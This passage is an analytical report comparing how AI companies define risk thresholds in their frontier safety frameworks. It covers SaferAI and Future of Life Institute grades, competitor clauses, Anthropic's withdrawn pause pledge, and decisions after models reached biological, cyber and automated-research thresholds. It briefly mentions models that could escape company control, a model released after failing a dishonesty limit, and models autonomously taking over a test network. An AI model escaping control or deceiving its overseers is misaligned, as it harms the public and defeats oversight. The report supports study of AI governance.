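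SaferAI first released results on the 65 criteria in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. SaferAI rescored xAI and Google DeepMind after they revised their frameworks, and closed the assessment before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Overall scores run from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. No company reached 50 per cent in any of the four areas. A company that adopted the best practice found at any company on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

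The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses a panel of experts instead of a checklist. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that the institute's Winter 2025 index graded eight companies and gave few grades above a C. For the Summer 2026 edition, *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The reviewers read a file of evidence on each company, decide how much each indicator matters, and give a letter grade for each area they know well. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

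The table sets these results beside SaferAI's.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: whole framework | Stelling and colleagues: risk tolerance | Future of Life Institute: safety framework, Summer 2026 | Future of Life Institute: overall, Winter 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | C+ | C+ | C |
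| G42 | 24% | 7% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | C- | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | C | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | D | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
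| Naver | 10% | 3% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No framework | No framework | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | No framework | D- | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | No framework | F | D | F |
| Mistral | No framework | No framework | F | Not graded | F |

(One passage in the Summer 2026 index gives OpenAI a C+ overall. The index's own grade table has a C, which fits OpenAI's score of 2.28, since a C+ starts at 2.3.)

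A company's overall score is a poor guide to how well it defines its limits. SaferAI rates Anthropic's framework highest overall but gives it only a median score for risk tolerance, and most of Anthropic's lead comes from governance and safeguards. Meta ranks fourth overall and first on risk tolerance.

The institute's reviewers found, as in earlier editions, that thresholds are "rarely quantitative", which leaves the public unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. It also reports that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed. This matters for companies whose thresholds depend on how much a model helps a novice, because a trial with volunteers is the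 most direct way to measure that help.

### How much of the score depends on numbers

All twelve companies score below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, partly because of how SaferAI built the score.

Three equally weighted criteria make up 80 per cent of the score. A company can describe in words the most risk it would accept, for instance as a scenario, attach a probability to that scenario, or put numbers on both the harm and its probability. The last option earns credit on all three criteria. SaferAI's example of a full answer is a less than 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The other 20 per cent depends on how the company set its tolerance, with half for consulting the public or regulators and half for justifying any large departure from the tolerances of other industries.

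Meta got 75, 10 and 0 per cent on the three main criteria and nothing for its process:

$$\frac{75+10+0}{3}\approx 28,\qquad 0.8\times 28+0.2\times 0\approx 22$$

Meta received its 75 per cent for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. The 10 per cent is generous, because Meta stated no probability, though it wrote that it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

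| | Limit in words | Scenario with a probability | Harm and probability both in numbers | Outside consultation | Justification | Risk-tolerance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 10% | 10% | |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
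| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 4% |

Two of SaferAI's three main criteria for risk tolerance require a probability, so about 53 per cent of the risk-tolerance score depends on giving numbers. A company that states its tolerance only in words could get no more than about 47 per cent, even if the wording and the process for setting the tolerance were flawless.

But the missing numbers explain only part of the result. With the two numerical criteria removed and the rest scaled up to 100, Meta would score 43 per cent, OpenAI and xAI 29 per cent each, and the other nine companies still 14 per cent or less. Most companies score badly because they haven't clearly said, even in words, how much risk is too much. Google DeepMind, for example, ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase.

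Numbers matter even less to the total. Risk tolerance accounts for just under 9 per cent of a framework's overall score, and SaferAI has separate criteria for numerical thresholds on capabilities and safeguards. The parts of the score that depend on numerical tolerances and thresholds add up to about 8.6 per cent. A company that used none of them could in principle score 91 per cent, so a framework that scores 18 per cent is missing a great deal besides numbers. If Meta attached a well-formed probability to each of its catastrophic outcomes, its overall score would rise by only about two points.

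SaferAI presents its criteria as an aspirational benchmark, not a test of compliance with the Seoul pledge. They are meant to show how far AI companies are from what established high-risk industries do, so asking for a probability is reasonable. The weighting would be unfair in a compliance test, because signatories may define thresholds without probabilities. Under the three criteria, a company also gets some credit for a clear scenario and more for each number it adds.

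A weakness of SaferAI's score is that it measures how completely a company states its limit, not whether the limit is sensible. A company that announced it would accept a 1-in-2 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people would meet all three main criteria. If it couldn't defend the figure, it would lose only the tenth of the score reserved for justification. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good.

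SaferAI's treatment of xAI also looks inconsistent. On the second criterion, OpenAI got 10 per cent for defining severe harm in deaths and dollars, although it gave no probability. xAI defined severe harm the same way and got 0, which accounts for the entire gap between OpenAI's 16 per cent and xAI's 13. SaferAI also gives xAI 0 for safeguard thresholds, writing that no company specifies a measurable one, such as a refusal rate. Yet xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 restricted queries, whatever its flaws, was measurable. Correcting either score would change xAI's overall score by no more than about one percentage point.

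### Why the raters disagree

The raters disagree most sharply about how Meta compares with Google DeepMind. SaferAI gives Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that scores companies on how well they are working to avert catastrophe, gives them 5 and 20 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues say they score only the commitments in a company's framework, whereas other raters also consider safety research and model cards. Their first ratings, in October 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. They dropped everything but the frameworks because companies publish very different amounts, which could favour the larger ones, and because a model card describes what a company did once rather than what it promises to keep doing. On the frameworks alone, Meta scores well for its threat scenarios and its plans to monitor released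 models, while Google DeepMind loses points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The category scores on AI Lab Watch fit this explanation. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 13 per cent for sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities, and 26 per cent for planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon. Meta got 0 for both. A company with a fairly good document but little else would get roughly this combination of ratings.

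The difference in scope can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Future of Life Institute's panel also graded frameworks separately and still put Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-). Reviewers liked how Google DeepMind matches its thresholds to a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. They praised Meta's threat modelling but criticised its treatment of chemical and biological risks and its undisclosed thresholds. The panel also had later evidence than SaferAI.

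A small change in scoring would reverse SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind. Meta averages about 21.3 across the four areas, and Google DeepMind about 20.5. For the promise to halt development if safeguards fall short, Meta gets 50 per cent and Google DeepMind 10. That criterion counts for 3.25 per cent of the total, so the difference is worth 1.3 points, and Google DeepMind would be ahead if the two had scored equally on it. Meta's promise applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, and a slightly stricter rater might have given it fewer points.

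The verdicts on xAI are easier to reconcile. SaferAI ranks it third on risk tolerance, largely because it put a figure on the harm it wants to prevent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw some useful thresholds, but called them "effectively non-binding" because xAI had no procedure linking a breach to a release decision and no body with clear authority to make that decision. SaferAI noticed the same gap, giving xAI 10 per cent for its rules on whether to proceed with a model and 5 per cent for treating risks, the lowest of the twelve companies. xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty was clear, but the company released Grok Code Fast 1 after the model had failed it. The reviewers' evidence predates xAI's framework of 30 June 2026, which dropped the remaining figures, so they will have no numbers to credit in the next edition.

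SaferAI and the institute agree that thresholds are too vague, but their findings aren't independent. The institute adopted SaferAI's structure, so its four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four areas. It also used SaferAI's underlying evidence to prepare the files for its reviewers. The reviewers did all the grading themselves, but if SaferAI had overlooked a relevant passage in a framework, as it may have with xAI's answer rate, they could easily have missed it too. The Midas Project's similar verdict from February 2025 is better corroboration because it came from a separate reading, although the texts it read were earlier ones.

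*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) proposes a way to make the thresholds comparable without grading them. It describes company thresholds as "often incomparable or unauditable", which lets a company justify releasing a model quickly while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its competitors. The proposed procedure would translate each company's wording on cyberattacks, biological risks and automated AI research into a numerical minimum standard, and specify the evidence an auditor would need to check it. This would be more useful than a grade to anyone deciding whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. But whoever translates the wording would have to decide how much help counts as "meaningful", which the companies avoided deciding.

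### What the grades leave out

SaferAI scores what companies write down, so it will underrate a company that does more than that and overrate one that does less. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but published no model card when it released Grok 4. It is also easier for a company to make promises it is unlikely to have to keep soon. Companies outside the leading five have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that weaker pressure to implement their commitments may be one reason.

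G42 is a special case because SaferAI helped to write its framework, a fact disclosed in the study. The company came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check for favouritism. Even without favouritism, a framework written with help from people who think in terms of the rating criteria will tend to meet them. SaferAI's help most plausibly raised G42's scores in governance, where the company got 90 per cent each for its management risk committee and its annual external audits. On risk tolerance, G42 got 7 per cent, the same as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

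Anthropic's 34 per cent is out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy. The institute's panel had later evidence and still ranked Anthropic's framework first, although one reviewer thought the company's retreat from its promise to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

The institute's grades are more current than SaferAI's but much harder to reconstruct. Readers can't work out how much of Anthropic's B- depends on its thresholds, because the reviewers set their own weights and their individual grades are secret. The grades also differ little at the bottom of the scale. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework, but each got a D- after reviewers gave some credit for safety teams and for signing safety commitments. xAI had published a framework that included several numbers and got a D, one step higher.

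The overall grades depend partly on matters that have little to do with thresholds, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This may make the letter grades harsher than another panel's. It matters less for the finding that thresholds are rarely quantitative, which anyone can check by reading the frameworks.

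Few companies have answered their critics in public. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed the institute's survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models. It argued that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the controls they need. It said that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

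Mistral has a reasonable point about who should control safeguards, but that doesn't explain why it has no threshold. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can decide which capabilities would be too dangerous to publish, and it has more reason to do so than a company that can switch its model off. Mistral also signed the Seoul pledge, which has no exemption for open models.

### Which harms need a threshold?

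The raters mostly asked how well companies limit catastrophes. Raman and colleagues also argue that companies concentrate on the misuse of advanced and "at times futuristic" capabilities at the expense of harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination against large numbers of people and misinformation that undermines social trust. They worry that a narrow list of harms lets the industry escape responsibility for slow damage, such as the erosion of democratic norms.

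The paper's first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After a workshop in December and written comments from outsiders, the paper also covered harms that arise gradually or from a model's limitations. Its final definition of an intolerable risk includes severe harm to human rights, inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms".

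In the text of the pledge preserved by AGORA, companies promise frameworks "focused on severe risks", but they are largely free to decide which risks those are. Nine of the twelve companies that SaferAI assessed monitor between two and four areas, usually chosen from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and most don't explain what they left out.

NVIDIA chose a wider list of risks, which includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. NVIDIA sorts models into five levels of risk, and the level determines who must approve the assessment. A business unit leader must approve it at level 4, and an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, must approve it at level 5.

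Cohere drops radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI from the usual list of dangers because it considers studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Such limits don't show that the dangers are small, however. Cohere is one of the few signatories to give a reason for leaving something out, and its reason resembles the one other companies give for not stating probabilities.

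Raters inevitably take a side in this dispute. SaferAI expects a framework to cover cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but not discrimination. It gives NVIDIA 25 per cent and Cohere 10 per cent for their coverage of known risks. Both might have scored higher under criteria written by Raman and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute grades current harms separately from frameworks, so a company can't improve its framework grade much by preventing them. One of its reviewers nevertheless criticised the companies' risk assessments for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not discussing how they chose the risks.

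The argument for a narrow list is that thresholds work best when a single model could suddenly cause irreversible harm, because the decision must then be made before release and only the developer can make it. Discrimination depends much more on how customers use a model, and they can often correct it once someone notices. Raman and colleagues accept part of this argument. For weapons, they would allow strict capability thresholds that stop development or release. For misinformation and similar harms, they would consider risk estimates together with a model's tendencies, and might restrict some uses or require safeguards without halting development. They would also let regulators keep models out of areas such as healthcare and lending while the risks are still very uncertain. Even under this wider approach, few models would be withheld because of bias. The dispute is largely about whether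 developers should be responsible for such harms.

Another argument for a wider list is that companies can collect data on harms that already happen. A developer can count how often a hiring model rejects equally qualified applicants from two groups, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics to count. If companies don't state numerical limits because they lack data, discrimination would be one of the easier places to start.

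### Who helped to set the limits?

Signatories promised in Seoul to define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. The frameworks contain almost no evidence of such input. Stelling and colleagues looked for a structured way of seeking the public's views on risk tolerance, or conditions under which a company would need a regulator's input. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0 per cent. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for writing that research and information shared through industry forums help to inform its thresholds. Companies may well have talked to officials in private, but they also promised to explain how outsiders take part, if at all, and the frameworks mostly don't.

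Some companies give outsiders a role, but only after the company has chosen its limit. G42 promises yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework promised an external review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its own procedures. OpenAI's framework provides for third parties to test its safeguards. A compliance auditor can find that a company broke its rule, but can't object that the rule allows too much risk. None of the twelve frameworks includes a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

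Raman and colleagues would instead have researchers and civil society assess how severe the wider social harms are, regulators decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers keep their models within that limit. They also report that The Future Society, a nonprofit, and its partners consulted on the question before the Paris summit. The resulting January 2025 report included a call for summit participants and the government-backed AI safety institutes to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary commitments.

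Consultation can change which risks are judged intolerable. Raman and colleagues expanded their list after outsiders read the draft. The process can be simple: an AI company could publish a draft threshold for comment, as the US nuclear regulator did with its safety goals. The company wouldn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe to ask people how much risk they would accept.

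## What happened when companies rewrote their thresholds or models reached them?

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all rewritten their frameworks at least once. All five loosened some of their commitments, and xAI went furthest, removing its last numerical limits in its June 2026 framework. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI built models that reached a threshold, or came so close that the companies couldn't tell whether the models had reached it.

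### Google DeepMind removes its figures

Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 and version 3.0 that September. Stelling and colleagues compared the two.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
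| Weapons | Mentions laboratory protocols and self-replicating agents | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | A small increase in risk relative to competitors can help to justify a release |

The "2x" was only an example, but it gave outsiders a number to check against, and the dates fixed the baseline. Suppose AI improved by 10 points a year on some index from 2020 to 2024 and by 15 points in 2025, and automated research then raised the pace to 20 points a year. That pace is double the 2020–2024 rate but only a third higher than the 2025 rate. Under the new wording, Google DeepMind could choose either comparison.

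Google DeepMind announced the new version under the title *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which describes the additions much better than the deletions. Some of the changes did make the framework stronger. The company extended it to manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of models, which the Future of Life Institute counts as progress. A single definition for cyberattacks may also be easier to apply than two. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the vaguer wording, and they lowered the company's scores for its thresholds and risk tolerance.

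### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to GovAI, Anthropic revised the policy several times before replacing it with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry.

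One of several reasons Anthropic published for the change was scientific. The company had expected its thresholds to produce clear moments of alarm that would persuade rivals and governments to act. Instead, it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

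The other reasons were political and practical. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher levels of protection to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

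These reasons are all connected to competition. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

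The scientific reason is the least convincing one for dropping the pledge. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous makes it harder to persuade other companies, but it is also a reason for caution, and Anthropic had treated it that way in 2025. The argument from competition is stronger, but it depends on a prediction that Anthropic would lose its influence if it paused and that nobody would follow. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, so withdrawing the promise before then removes most of its value.

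The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this kind of change a "moving goalpost". They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse the change. Meta also expanded its framework, which in 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, by adding provisions on loss of control. The reviewers still considered the industry's efforts on loss of control "entirely inadequate".

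Anthropic did keep some conditional promises. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
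| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

No row requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge, whose promise to hold back an intolerably risky model has no exception for companies with careless competitors.

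### How competitor clauses work

A *competitor clause* lets a company judge its risk, or relax its safeguards, based on what other developers do. Some companies build the clause into the threshold. Google DeepMind compares a model's capabilities with those of "widely available" models, and Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. As more dangerous models become available, a new model has to be more dangerous to cross either threshold.

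Other clauses let a company weaken its safeguards if competitors lack similar ones. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards in this situation because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to reduce its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

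These conditions make OpenAI's clause one of the more careful ones, but they don't prevent companies from lowering their standards together. Suppose (with invented figures) that five companies have equally capable models. One is careless, and its model adds 10 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The other four keep to fixed limits of 1 in 10,000 each, so if the risks add up, the total is 14 in 10,000. If each of the four then relaxes its limit to 5 in 10,000, each still adds half as much risk as the careless company, but the total rises to 30 in 10,000.

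| Company relaxing its limit | Total before (per 10,000) | Total after (per 10,000) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 18 | 29% |
| Second | 18 | 22 | 22% |
| Third | 22 | 26 | 18% |
| Fourth | 26 | 30 | 15% |

All four companies add the same amount of risk, but each addition is a smaller percentage increase than the one before because the total has grown. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would stop the process at the first step if a 29 per cent increase counts as meaningful. The framework doesn't give a figure, so OpenAI would have to decide whether it does.

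The best defence of competitor clauses is that the total risk from misuse may not be the sum of each company's risk. If attackers can easily switch to the careless company's model, the total may stay close to 10 in 10,000 whatever the other four do, and their strict safeguards mostly drive away customers. This argument is weaker if the careless company's model is less capable or harder to get. It doesn't work for loss of control, because a model that escapes from one company is an additional danger however badly another company behaves.

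The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the signatories, raises a related concern about fairness. According to Stelling and colleagues, it argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is true, and a rule that penalises careful companies may not last. But the concern supports binding every company to the same limit at least as much as it supports letting each company loosen its own. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the industry may need a way to coordinate.

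Companies have mostly supported a coordinated slowdown or pause on condition that others take part. Within days of one another in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such proposal depends on several companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms, and that no company committed to move first.

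Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits at Anthropic, where he is chief executive, to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. This mechanism probably works best for safeguards that demand little of a company relative to the talent or goodwill they attract, and an open-ended pause is much harder to copy.

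Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains a useful check on arguments about competitors. If the company relies heavily on such an argument to proceed while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish its comparison with competitors and explain how it affected the decision. In that case, its board and its oversight trust must both approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others have already created. These requirements wouldn't stop standards from falling, but they would let outsiders see it happening.

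### Did the companies explain their changes?

The signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly announced and explained the change. Anthropic has the best record of doing this. Its policy ends with a dated list of every revision since 2023, usually with reasons. In October 2024, Anthropic began to allow six months between full assessments instead of three, because staff on the shorter cycle were testing often when they could have been improving their methods. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one. Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of the policy as proof that a company can explain even a major retreat in detail.

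On 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying its ASL-3 security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That is plausible, but the timing leaves some doubt, and an insider who stole a model and posted it online would also give many people access without safeguards.

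OpenAI met the duty to explain changes by openly describing its adjustment clause when it released the new framework. Google DeepMind met it only in part, because it announced its revision without clearly justifying the vaguer thresholds. xAI gave no public reason for dropping its draft's cyber limits in August 2025. The duty is weak because a company can fulfil it with a bad explanation and nobody has the authority to reject the change.

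### Biological weapons: "cannot rule out"

Four decisions show what companies do when a model reaches a threshold or may have reached one.

| Date | Threshold | Verdict | Main evidence | Who decided | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, known weapons | Not ruled out | Tests of biological knowledge | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 protections |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Treated as reached | No definitive evidence either way | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards for High models |
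| September 2026 | OpenAI, Critical (cyberattacks) | Reached | Tests and expert assessments | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards during development as well as on release |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, automated AI research | Reached | Expected progress | Anthropic, in a securities filing | Security, monitoring and outside review |

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first version of the safeguards it still maintains. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but, unlike with earlier models, could not rule it out.

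Two months later, in July, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software for its user. It treated the system as its first High model for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI had already described earlier models as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices", as METR recorded. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

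In both cases, a verbal threshold worked even though nobody could say whether a model had crossed it. This was probably easier because the response was affordable. Anthropic says it could introduce the ASL-3 protections on its own at a reasonable cost, and a company that has to add filters can still sell its model. Stopping development would have been much more expensive, and Anthropic later withdrew that kind of promise.

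Precautionary decisions can also last a long time. In August 2026, more than a year later, Anthropic was still acting "as though its models have crossed" the threshold for known weapons, according to a news item on the investment site Webull. Safeguards then matter more than the assessment of the model's abilities, and they can fail without anyone noticing. The blog ai.rud.is (2026), in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its past assessment of the risk from known weapons. Because it had not set a limit on residual risk, it could only adjust a verbal rating, not say whether the gap had taken it over a limit.

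### Cyberattacks: OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's decision about Astra was the first of the four in which a company declared that a model had definitely reached a threshold. The threshold was the highest in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra had reached it, then confirmed on 1 September 2026 that it had. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in mid-November.

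On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an independent check, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The institute had both models attack its hardest simulated company network. In every run that finished, the models took over the network without human help, which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done. The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

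The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right way to test for a capability threshold but provides little evidence about the residual risk from the versions that OpenAI sells. Unlike a company judging its own model, the institute had no product to release.

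A Critical rating halts development only until OpenAI has specified its safeguards, and the company may release the model once it judges the risk sufficiently low. The public can now be fairly confident that the models crossed the capability threshold, but OpenAI has published no number that an outside tester could check to see whether the safeguards are strong enough.

### Faster AI research: a threshold met by expectation

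Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers the company's own rate of progress as well as the abilities of any single model. Anthropic worries that if AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Version 3.4 of its policy gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, automation must plausibly explain much of the difference, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

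As in version 2.2, doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. This requires much more than doubling researchers' output, because doubling the work doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July, clarifying that steady or slowing progress would not count as reaching it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company said the threshold is meant to capture the start of self-reinforcing improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

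Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July, a week after that revision, and put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR studied an unredacted copy and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

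METR also carried out a broader study, in which a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main finding, AP (2026) reported, was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The range of speed estimates is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so METR can't tell from them which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

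Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. It announced this on 10 November in an amended filing for its planned share sale, and said that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

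Acting on expectations makes sense for this danger because benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Zinner reports that this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions also protect the company's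 commercial lead.

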